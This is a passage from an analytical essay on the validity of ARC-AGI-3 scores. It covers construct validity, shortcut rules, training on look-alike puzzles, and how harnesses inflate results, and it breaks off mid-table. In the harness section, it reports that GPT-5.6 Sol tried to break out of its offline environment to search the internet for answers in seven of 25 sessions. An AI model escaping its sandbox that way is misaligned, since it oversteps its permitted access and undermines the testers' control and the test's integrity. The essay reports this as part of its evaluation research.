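In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing predictions instead. If the questionnaire measures anxiety, people should score higher just before an operation than a month after it, and the size of their vocabulary should have little effect on their score. Each correct prediction is evidence that the score measures anxiety.

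According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), Samuel Messick, a specialist in testing, held that testers should validate the inferences people draw from a score rather than the test itself. A driving theory test may be good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park. So whether ARC-AGI-3 is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

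Michael Kane, who also worked on educational testing, divided the reasoning from a performance to a conclusion into steps, any of which can fail. The table applies three of these steps to Astra.

| Link | From | To | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Astra's moves in 55 games | A score of 99.9% | A faulty scoring rule or human baseline |
| Generalisation | The score on those games | A similar score on other games of the same kind | Too few games, or leaked ones |
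| Extrapolation | Success at games of that kind | Abstract reasoning on unfamiliar tasks | A method that works only on such games |

Scoring is the strongest part of the argument. ARC Prize's human baseline has flaws, but Astra averaged about half as many actions per level as the baseline, so a somewhat different baseline would not have changed the result much.

Cronbach and Meehl's approach suggests how to check whether a high score shows abstract reasoning. A system that solves grid puzzles by abstract reasoning should find the rule that the examples illustrate. It should still find the rule when an irrelevant detail changes, and it should be able to apply the rule to more grids and use it for other purposes. Systems that can't reason abstractly should score low.

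### Big claims from narrow tests

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues criticised AI researchers for treating a few popular benchmarks as measures of general progress. Their main examples were ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language exercises. They compared these to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Any dataset is a limited selection made for a particular purpose, so they argued that no score on one can measure general ability in vision or language.

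Both benchmarks are now historical, but the argument also applies to tests with "AGI" in their name. Chollet originally named his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it became ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other AI benchmarks also called ARC. The added letters are therefore not evidence that the test measures general intelligence.

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these down to 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark.

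About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who judged the same paper agreed only moderately.

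Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. ARC-AGI-3 came too late for their review, but it does fairly well against the list.

| Recommendation | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Defined, but four abilities share one score |
| Measure nothing else | The games need no language or factual knowledge |
| Use a representative set of tasks | Designers wrote and selected the games by hand |
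| Explain any reuse of older data | The games are new |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | 110 of the 135 games are hidden |
| Compare models with statistics | ARC Prize gave Astra's score without a margin of error |
| Analyse errors | ARC Prize has studied replays and reasoning records |
| Argue for the test's validity | ARC Prize ties the scoring rule to its idea of intelligence |

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) begins with the claim instead of the benchmark. It objects to supporting grand claims about general reasoning with results on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

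Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief on this framework, gives the example of an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Solving them does not by itself show that the system reasons like an expert mathematician, because that also takes adaptability, common sense and much else.

Under this framework, Astra's score is nearly enough to support the claim that it learns unfamiliar grid games efficiently. The claim that it can reason abstractly about unfamiliar problems also requires evidence of how it plays and how it performs on problems that look nothing like these games.

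### Right answers from unintended rules

A puzzle's examples often fit more than one rule. A solver may therefore produce the right grid using a rule the designers did not intend.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looks at how often this happens. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of easy ARC-style puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Three models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 480 test grids. For each grid, the model had to give its answer and state the rule behind it in plain English. The researchers then classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong because it did not fit them.

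In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects and keep those in between. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and Gemini's answer for the test grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the solver should pick out the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

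The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
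| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored almost three percentage points higher than people. If a success counts only when the solver also gave the intended rule, o3's score falls to 55% of all grids. People's score falls to between 54%, if none of their unclear rules was the intended one, and 67%, if those rules were like the rest. The second assumption is more plausible, and under it o3 scores about 12 points lower than people.

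A score can also understate a model's ability, as happened when the models saw the puzzles as pictures. Their scores fell sharply. Only 29% of o3's grids were right, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini got 6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 24%. Gemini had often understood the puzzle but could not produce the grid, partly because the models had trouble reading the grid's size from an image.

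A model might make up its stated rule after reaching its answer. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases they examined. A more serious difficulty is that the people saw coloured pictures, while the models were given numbers. People looking at a red square would not think to use its code number, 2. They might take similar shortcuts if they worked from rows of digits, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that this is untested. They reply that others had used scores in this format to claim that models reason as people do.

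It is also debatable whether an unintended rule is a failure. A rule that fits every example is a real discovery about the examples, even if most people would not think of it. It should be judged by whether it keeps working. A rule that depends on colour codes will break as soon as someone changes the codes, unlike a rule about top and bottom.

In a small follow-up with a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public puzzles with ten symbols and changed nothing else. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. They ran each version twice.

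| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Replacing the digits with punctuation should make no difference to a solver who has grasped the rule. Beger and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digit encoding through training on ARC tasks. That is a likely explanation, but models may also find punctuation harder to read than digits. Testing them on unrelated grid exercises in both formats would help to separate these explanations. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

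### Using a rule more than once

Someone who understands the rule "the longest bar turns red" can do more with it than colour one grid. They can spot a mistake in another person's answer or make up a new example. *PotARCin* tests five such uses of a rule, after showing a model the normal examples:

- writing a computer program that carries out the rule
- judging whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
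- inventing a new pair that follows it
- repairing a faulty pair
- working backwards from an output grid to a possible input

Five models from early 2026 solved 63% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the normal way, but managed all five uses on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they managed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. A solver with a 90% chance on each of five unrelated questions would get all five right only 59% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their separate scores, because a puzzle that was easy in one way was usually easy in the others.

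The study also has no human comparison for the five uses. Two or three members of the research team tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the right output grid. Most people cannot write a computer program, so they would fail the full test even on a puzzle they understood. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort. The 1% to 8% result is therefore poor evidence that models fall short of people.

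A follow-up test in *PotARCin* is more informative because it compares GPT-5.4 with itself. The test used ten new versions of the questions for 20 puzzles on which the model had already succeeded in all five ways. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version for 15 of the 20 puzzles, so a single success had overstated how well it grasped these rules.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found the same unreliability when they asked models only for output grids. They built a program that generates new puzzles about the 16 ConceptARC concepts, checked 1,600 of them by hand, and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in 23%.

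If the model's successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles (0.63 multiplied by itself ten times), not 23%. So it had learned to apply the rule in many puzzles. Careless slips explain some of the other failures. A solver who knows the rule but gets one grid in 20 wrong will solve all ten only 60% of the time. But slips at that rate would not lower the share to 23%, so the model must often have had a rule that was incomplete or that it could not apply reliably.

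The same study contains some of the best evidence that models do form abstractions. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activations inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared puzzles three at a time, two of which needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, while the third needed a different one. At the point in the network where the effect was clearest, the activations for the two matching puzzles were closer together 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell only to 72% when all the puzzles in a comparison looked alike. A simple measure of visual features scored 60%.

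The model had therefore sorted puzzles partly by the action they require, across very different scenes. Mondorf and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model uses this information to find its answers. One could test this by changing the model's internal numbers for a recolouring puzzle to resemble those for a moving puzzle, and seeing whether it starts moving things.

### Training on similar puzzles

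Holding tasks back was meant to stop models from memorising answers. ARC Prize now thinks that this was not enough for its first two tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get around it:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, if necessary until there are millions of puzzles.

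A hidden puzzle will then probably resemble something the model has practised. The model has much less to work out for itself, even though it has not memorised the answer. By Chollet's measure, the same score therefore indicates less intelligence.

ARC Prize's evidence that this has happened comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as rows of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Its reasoning still included the words "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours that 3 and 6 stand for in ARC puzzles. This pairing is not an obvious guess, because the standard colour codes for computer terminals use 3 for yellow and 6 for cyan.

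This remark is very strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training. It is much weaker evidence that Google trained it on masses of invented puzzles, because the colour code also appears in public puzzle collections and the software written for them. ARC Prize leaves open whether the exposure was deliberate. The remark also doesn't show how many points the training added to Gemini's score. To measure that, someone would have to train two versions of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and compare their scores on hidden tasks.

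Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on their 1,600 puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, these figures rose to 77% and 58%, higher than for any of the large language models they tested. The share of correct grids more than quadrupled, although the network's ability to learn had not changed. These were extra examples of the same rules, which help more than practice on similar rules does.

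Bean and colleagues describe a slower process that can happen even when no puzzles are in the training data. When many people work on one benchmark for years, they keep the methods that suit it. The ARC contests have run on and off since 2020, and each year's entrants can study the previous winners' published code.

People also get better at puzzles with practice, which does not mean they have stopped reasoning. A model that has worked through a million puzzles may likewise have learned abstractions that it can use elsewhere. But after that much practice, its score on further puzzles cannot show whether it has, or how well it copes with unfamiliar problems.

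### Small solvers for grid puzzles

Several very small networks have scored surprisingly well, even though they plainly lack broad reasoning ability and cannot read a sentence or play a game. This suggests that abstract reasoning is not the only way to get a high score.

The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It starts with a guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this refinement loop up to 16 times. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also finds that repeated refinement contributed much more than the hierarchical design to the score of a similar network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

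| System | What is notable about it | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| A simplified version of it | Simpler, with a better score | 50% | 8% |
| mvakde's transformer | Training and testing cost 67 cents | 44% | 7% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tested by ARC Prize on hidden tasks | 32% | 2% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters and no training before the test | 20% | 4% |

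The scores do not all come from the same set of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents the simplified version. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, although it could discuss almost any subject.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, describes the third system, a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learns from the example grids of all the puzzles together, including the test puzzles, but not from the test answers. It also learns a set of numbers for each puzzle, in effect a label for that puzzle's rule. Removing either these labels or the part of the design that encodes each cell's position in the grid lowered the score from 44% to 24%. Much of the network's success therefore came from a person's choice of how to represent grid puzzles.

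mvakde also disputes how small the Tiny Recursive Model really is. It stores its own labels for puzzles in more than 100 million further numbers, which the figure of 7 million leaves out. That makes it less tiny, but it is still minute next to a commercial language model.

The small networks may be doing some abstract reasoning, since each one gets a few examples of a new rule and often applies it correctly to a new grid, as the test requires. But the results show that a system can do this with coloured grids and nothing else, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is almost no evidence of a general ability to reason about unfamiliar things. The offline entry that scored 91% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest shows that the same applies to much higher scores, although the leading entries used far larger models than these networks.

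In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". The small solvers fit this claim well if "non-zero" can mean an ability confined to one kind of puzzle.

mvakde goes further and argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles, and have not learned general abstract reasoning. The main evidence is that their scores dropped sharply when ARC-AGI-2 replaced ARC-AGI-1. If they had learned to reason, mvakde thinks, they would have done well on both.

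A harder test lowers almost anyone's score, so the drop alone proves little. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2. Yet their accuracy was similar, at 64% on the public evaluation tasks of the first test and 66% on the second. People coped with the harder puzzles by spending longer on them, which the models of early 2025 could not do. This supports mvakde's view of those models, but it is less convincing for later ones, which have done well on ARC-AGI-2 and on games in a completely different format.

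Simple methods have done much worse on the games. In a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, the winning entry scored 12.58% using a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen, to avoid pointless clicks. The runner-up kept a map of every screen it had reached and scored 6.71%. Both searched for a winning combination by informed trial and error, which the final scoring rule penalizes heavily.

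### Hidden games unlike the public ones

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to limit how much a model can gain from training on look-alike tasks. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has more private games than public ones. The private games mostly use different mechanics, so a model trained on variations of the public games will have learned only a small part of what it needs.

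Other tests suggest that models do worse on new material. The language models in *ConceptARC at Scale* averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on new puzzles about the same concepts. Leaked answers and practice on the old puzzles could easily account for part of the gap, though some of the new puzzles may also be harder. Those about counting, for instance, show the total in an unusual way, as coloured stripes drawn over the grid.

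Hiding the test games offers less protection against a developer who trains a model on a wide variety of home-made games, because all ARC-AGI-3 games share the same format and basic ideas about objects and space. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this kind of training "domain-specific overfitting" and says ARC Prize will discount the resulting scores "to the extent possible", but ARC Prize cannot see a company's training data.

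The hidden games protect well against memorised solutions but only partly against practice on similar games. OpenAI could largely settle the question for Astra by publishing how many ARC-like games, if any, the model trained on.

### Astra's notes on the games

A score shows only that a system succeeded, but for Astra there is also some evidence of how. ARC Prize studied the notes the model kept as it played and found that it had invented a compact notation for each game. For example, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a certain order. Other lines record where each control is on the screen and what it does, or where the player is, which way it is facing and whether it is carrying anything.

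Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that earlier models would mistake an unfamiliar game for Battleships or Pac-Man and then be unable to drop the idea. Astra's notes, by contrast, describe the objects and rules of the game it was playing.

Astra's efficiency supports the same conclusion. It usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline, which rules out trying moves at random until something works. ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems, even in games they won, to explore far more than people.

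In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the combat rules and another for moving guards. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. These programs are more convincing evidence than the notes, because a program that predicts the next screen has to contain something close to the real rule, while a rule written in the notes may play no part in choosing the moves.

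There are three reasons for caution. ARC Prize chose which notes to publish and, unlike Beger and colleagues with the grid puzzles, has not counted how often Astra's rules were right. The published examples presumably come from public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others secret. And the visible notes may not explain the 99.9% score, because with that harness Astra also kept, from move to move, some reasoning that ARC Prize could not read.

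ARC Prize could deal with the first of these by giving Astra's notes from hidden games to a person or a second AI model, and counting how often that reader correctly predicts what a move will do. It could also change a rule halfway through a game. A player with a model of the game should notice that a prediction has failed and revise the model within a few moves.

Even as it stands, this is better evidence of abstract reasoning than anything available for the grid-puzzle scores. Correct, game-specific rules and short solutions are hard to explain unless Astra worked out how the games operate. Training on similar games could have taught it to do this for games on a grid, so the evidence is strong for reasoning within that format but much weaker for reasoning in other formats.

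### What 55 games can show

Astra's score of 99.9% implies that it finished all 55 semi-private games. In a game with six levels, the last level carries 6/21 (29%) of the weight. Missing only that level in one game would have lowered Astra's total score by about half a point, but its score was only a tenth of a point below 100%.

Astra finished all 55 games, but it might still fail others that these designers could write. If the 55 are a random sample of all such games, the chance of a perfect record is the share of those games that Astra would finish, raised to the 55th power.

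| True failure rate | Chance of finishing all 55 games |
|---|---|
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.3% |

The usual statistical standard rules out a failure rate only if it would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Astra could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 5%, or one game in 19. Astra would have to finish about 300 games without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

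The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because 99.9% was the best of six results. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with the same harness, and the other five runs scored between 96.7% and 98.6%. Those five runs may have included unfinished games or only slower play. If the six runs were independent, a system that fails 5.3% of games would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one perfect run. They were not fully independent, because all six used the same games, but reporting the best of several attempts usually makes a system look more reliable than it is.

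A failure rate of 5%, or even 8%, would be excellent, and far lower than most people's at the first attempt. Astra would very probably finish most new games from the same designers, so the generalisation link is well supported.

The calculation does not support the same conclusion about other kinds of task. It assumes that the 55 games are a fair sample, but they represent only what one studio wrote under one set of design rules. The games differ a good deal because the designers rejected any that were too similar, which makes them a better sample of abstract problems than 55 variations on one game would be. But they all have fixed rules and a definite goal. If Astra's method depends on those features, it could have finished all 55 games and still fail half the time on problems without them.

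## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

Astra got its near-perfect score with one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used. With the other, the same model scored 62.7%, which would not count as solving the test. Anyone who cites the near-perfect score as evidence of the model's intelligence has to decide how much of it is due to the model rather than the harness.

### What a harness keeps between moves

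A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so before every move in ARC-AGI-3 the harness has to send it the current screen and any information about the game so far that it is supposed to use. Most leading models also generate hidden reasoning before they reply, and the harness determines whether that reasoning is included in later requests.

In the invented game with coloured rings and walls, the model works out in its hidden reasoning at move 10 that the yellow ring opens the yellow walls, rejects two other theories and plans six moves. Its reply is just "left". ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the reply and discards the reasoning, so the model has to work out the rule again at move 11 unless it put a note in its reply.

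ARC Prize originally told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not suggest taking notes. It later rewrote the instructions to explicitly invite notes, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. So even the "standard" harness has changed since launch.

Long games cause another problem, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 screens at most. The alternative is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

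| | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Typical coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries over | Notes in the model's replies | Notes and hidden reasoning | Files and a log of the game |
| When the history gets long | The oldest part disappears | A summary replaces it | The model can search the log |
| Can the model run programs? | No | No | Yes |

A "provider adapter" is ARC Prize's name for a harness that uses the memory features a model's developer offers its customers.

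### Harnesses built for the games

Before the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with one of these harnesses, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

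The tr87 result shows that models could read the screens and use the controls, as ARC Prize concluded, since the right strategy was enough to win. ARC Prize also concluded that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, but the example does not show this. The builders had seen ls20, ft09 and vc33, but neither tr87 nor bp35. The harness succeeded on tr87 and failed on bp35, a game that few people finish.

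ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly self-reported results, shows a score of 50.2% on the public games for what appears to be the same harness. The entry describes a coding agent by Alexis Fox and colleagues that searches the game logs and writes short programs.

By the end of July, the public games were no longer a challenge for systems like this. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported about 99% with a harness called Schema, and the community leaderboard lists three other harnesses with scores from 99% to 100%. Official scores on the hidden games did not pass 8% until late July. Each of the three listed harnesses makes the model check its theory of a game against the moves it has already recorded. This check is useful, but a person supplied it, and the developers could refine their harnesses on the same games for which they reported scores.

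A model soon scored highly with much simpler software. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by the developer Jeremy Berman. He gave Claude Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, but no code written specifically for ARC. The model finished 24 of the 25 public games and scored 96.2%. It wrote 269 programs while playing, including working simulators of nine games.

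Berman then put GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up, but with OpenAI's coding program instead of Anthropic's. It scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many actions as Opus 5. In seven of the 25 sessions, it tried to break out of its offline environment to look for answers on the internet, which Opus 5 never did.

In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and let it use memory and code. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that it scored 5.2% with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenClaw differs from Berman's set-up, so the difference between the models cannot explain the whole gap between 5.2% and 96.2%. But neither set-up contained a worked-out strategy for the games, and a newer model seems to have made much better use of a computer and a memory.

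### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI investigated Sol's low official score and found that the model was spending a long time on each move and making little progress. It attributed this to the discarded reasoning and the disappearing history. On 29 July it published a comparison in which it kept Sol's hidden reasoning between moves and turned on compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

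OpenAI did not give the model any strategies or tools. It uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, and it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Sol still scored below 48%, OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. The two scores come from different harnesses and different games. Sol's is from the public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private set. Sol had scored 7.8% on that set with the official harness. If the settings had raised that score by the same factor as on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%, which is still below Opus 5's score.

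It is unclear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol did better on the public games, but one model's results are not enough to show that they are easier.

### Astra and its successors

ARC Prize itself ran Astra with both harnesses on the same 55 hidden games, so this is the cleanest comparison so far. The table shows the four highest levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. It also shows the cost ARC Prize published for each run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

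| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the standard harness, Astra scored much lower and cost more to run at lower effort, because it took more moves. With the adapter, effort made little difference. Effort probably matters more with the standard harness because a model that loses its reasoning can partly make up for that by reasoning more each time.

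Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none". If that setting turns off hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so its better handling of long histories must have been enough for a very high score, perhaps together with Astra's visible output.

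The title of that article goes too far. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's July study and scored only 38.3%, so the harness cannot have produced 99.9% by itself. The two models played different games in those tests, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. Astra also scored far higher than Sol when both used the standard harness on the same games. Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% exaggerates the model's improvement, because both the model and the harness changed.

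Newer models also did better with an adapter. Faisal reports the standard scores below and the adapter scores for OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The page's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores, so the 97.72% is probably an adapter score too.

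The harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two with the adapter. The harness also affects whether the benchmark counts as solved, since the adapter scores are too close together to separate the models well, while the standard scores are more than 30 points apart. Fable 5.2 may simply be better at writing useful notes in its replies, which is a narrower skill than learning a game.

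### Why ARC Prize changed its policy

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard would test models without a harness, giving each one the same short instructions and no tools. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a harness can contain a great deal of human intelligence. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. It argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding", just as its human testers had needed no training, advice or tools.

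Notes from another AI system can add intelligence in the same way. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about them. The score shows that Gemini could follow the manuals, but GPT-5.6 had already done much of the learning that the test is supposed to measure.

OpenAI's objection concerns a different kind of help, which is letting the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The model produced that reasoning itself, so keeping it adds no human intelligence. Discarding it creates a handicap that neither the human testers nor customers who use the recommended settings face. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would also play badly.

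ARC Prize accepted much of this view within weeks. When Opus 5 set its record on 24 July, official scores still excluded harnesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. After OpenAI published its study five days later, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but that general settings were acceptable if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer could use them. He said ARC Prize had already discussed with OpenAI how best to test its models, especially with compaction.

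On 3 September, ARC Prize announced Astra's results and said it would report both kinds of score from then on and label each one. In its testing policy, ARC Prize writes that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

Chollet's distinction is good because it depends on what the harness adds rather than on how much it raises the score. But he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning that an adapter preserves, so they have to take the company's word that it contains only the model's own work.

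The boundary between model and harness can also move. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that companies would build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. If a company did the same with a harness's method for testing theories, a technique that once disqualified a score would then count as the model's own ability.

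### Trying the same set-up on unrelated tasks

To find out whether a harness helps generally or only with one test, testers could freeze it, then choose tasks that its builders did not know about, such as tracing a fault in a large program or replanning deliveries as orders change. They would run the same model on these tasks with and without the harness, on the same budget.

Suppose two harnesses both raise a model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95%. On other tasks, the first raises the model's success rate from 40% to 60%, while the second leaves it at 40%. The first harness lets the model use abilities that apply widely. The second probably contains knowledge about grid games, so the 95% score it produces is weak evidence of the model's intelligence.

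Memory settings have a good chance of passing, because most long tasks are easier for a system that remembers what it has done. OpenAI uses these settings in its products for all kinds of work, and says that discarding reasoning lowered its models' scores on at least one other benchmark. However, in its July study, OpenAI made the comparison only on ARC-AGI-3. Game manuals like those in Bedi's experiment would almost certainly fail.

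Coding harnesses are harder to predict. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a kit developers use to build many kinds of agent, but a program written for the games checks and carries out the agent's moves. Frieder used the Codex software for both the grid puzzles and the games, but with a different procedure for each. These results suggest that much of the software is general, but they don't measure how much it helps outside ARC.

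There is also some evidence that game-specific help is becoming unnecessary. Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize in June with a harness similar to Duke's, and ARC Prize reports that the team's model played worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise. If models can now write their own tools, less of a high score is due to the people who built the harness. The ability to improvise tools for an unfamiliar game could also help with many other tasks, but only results on those tasks can show whether it does.

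## Whether ability on one test implies general ability

Even if the 99.9% score is due to Astra rather than its harness, and reflects real abstract reasoning about unfamiliar games, concluding that Astra has general intelligence requires a second inference. Psychologists often make a similar inference about people, because someone who does well on a short puzzle test will probably also do well on tests of vocabulary, memory and arithmetic. AI models' scores on different tests also rise and fall together, but this is weaker evidence of general ability than it would be in people.

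### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on very different ones. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

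Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind all the scores. In the simplest version of his model, each score has two parts:

score = loading × g + specific part

The loading is how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, such as a skill that only this test needs, or luck on the day. Both g and the scores are in standard deviations from the average. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

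The table shows an invented person whose g is one standard deviation above average.

| Test | Loading | Loading × g | Specific part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
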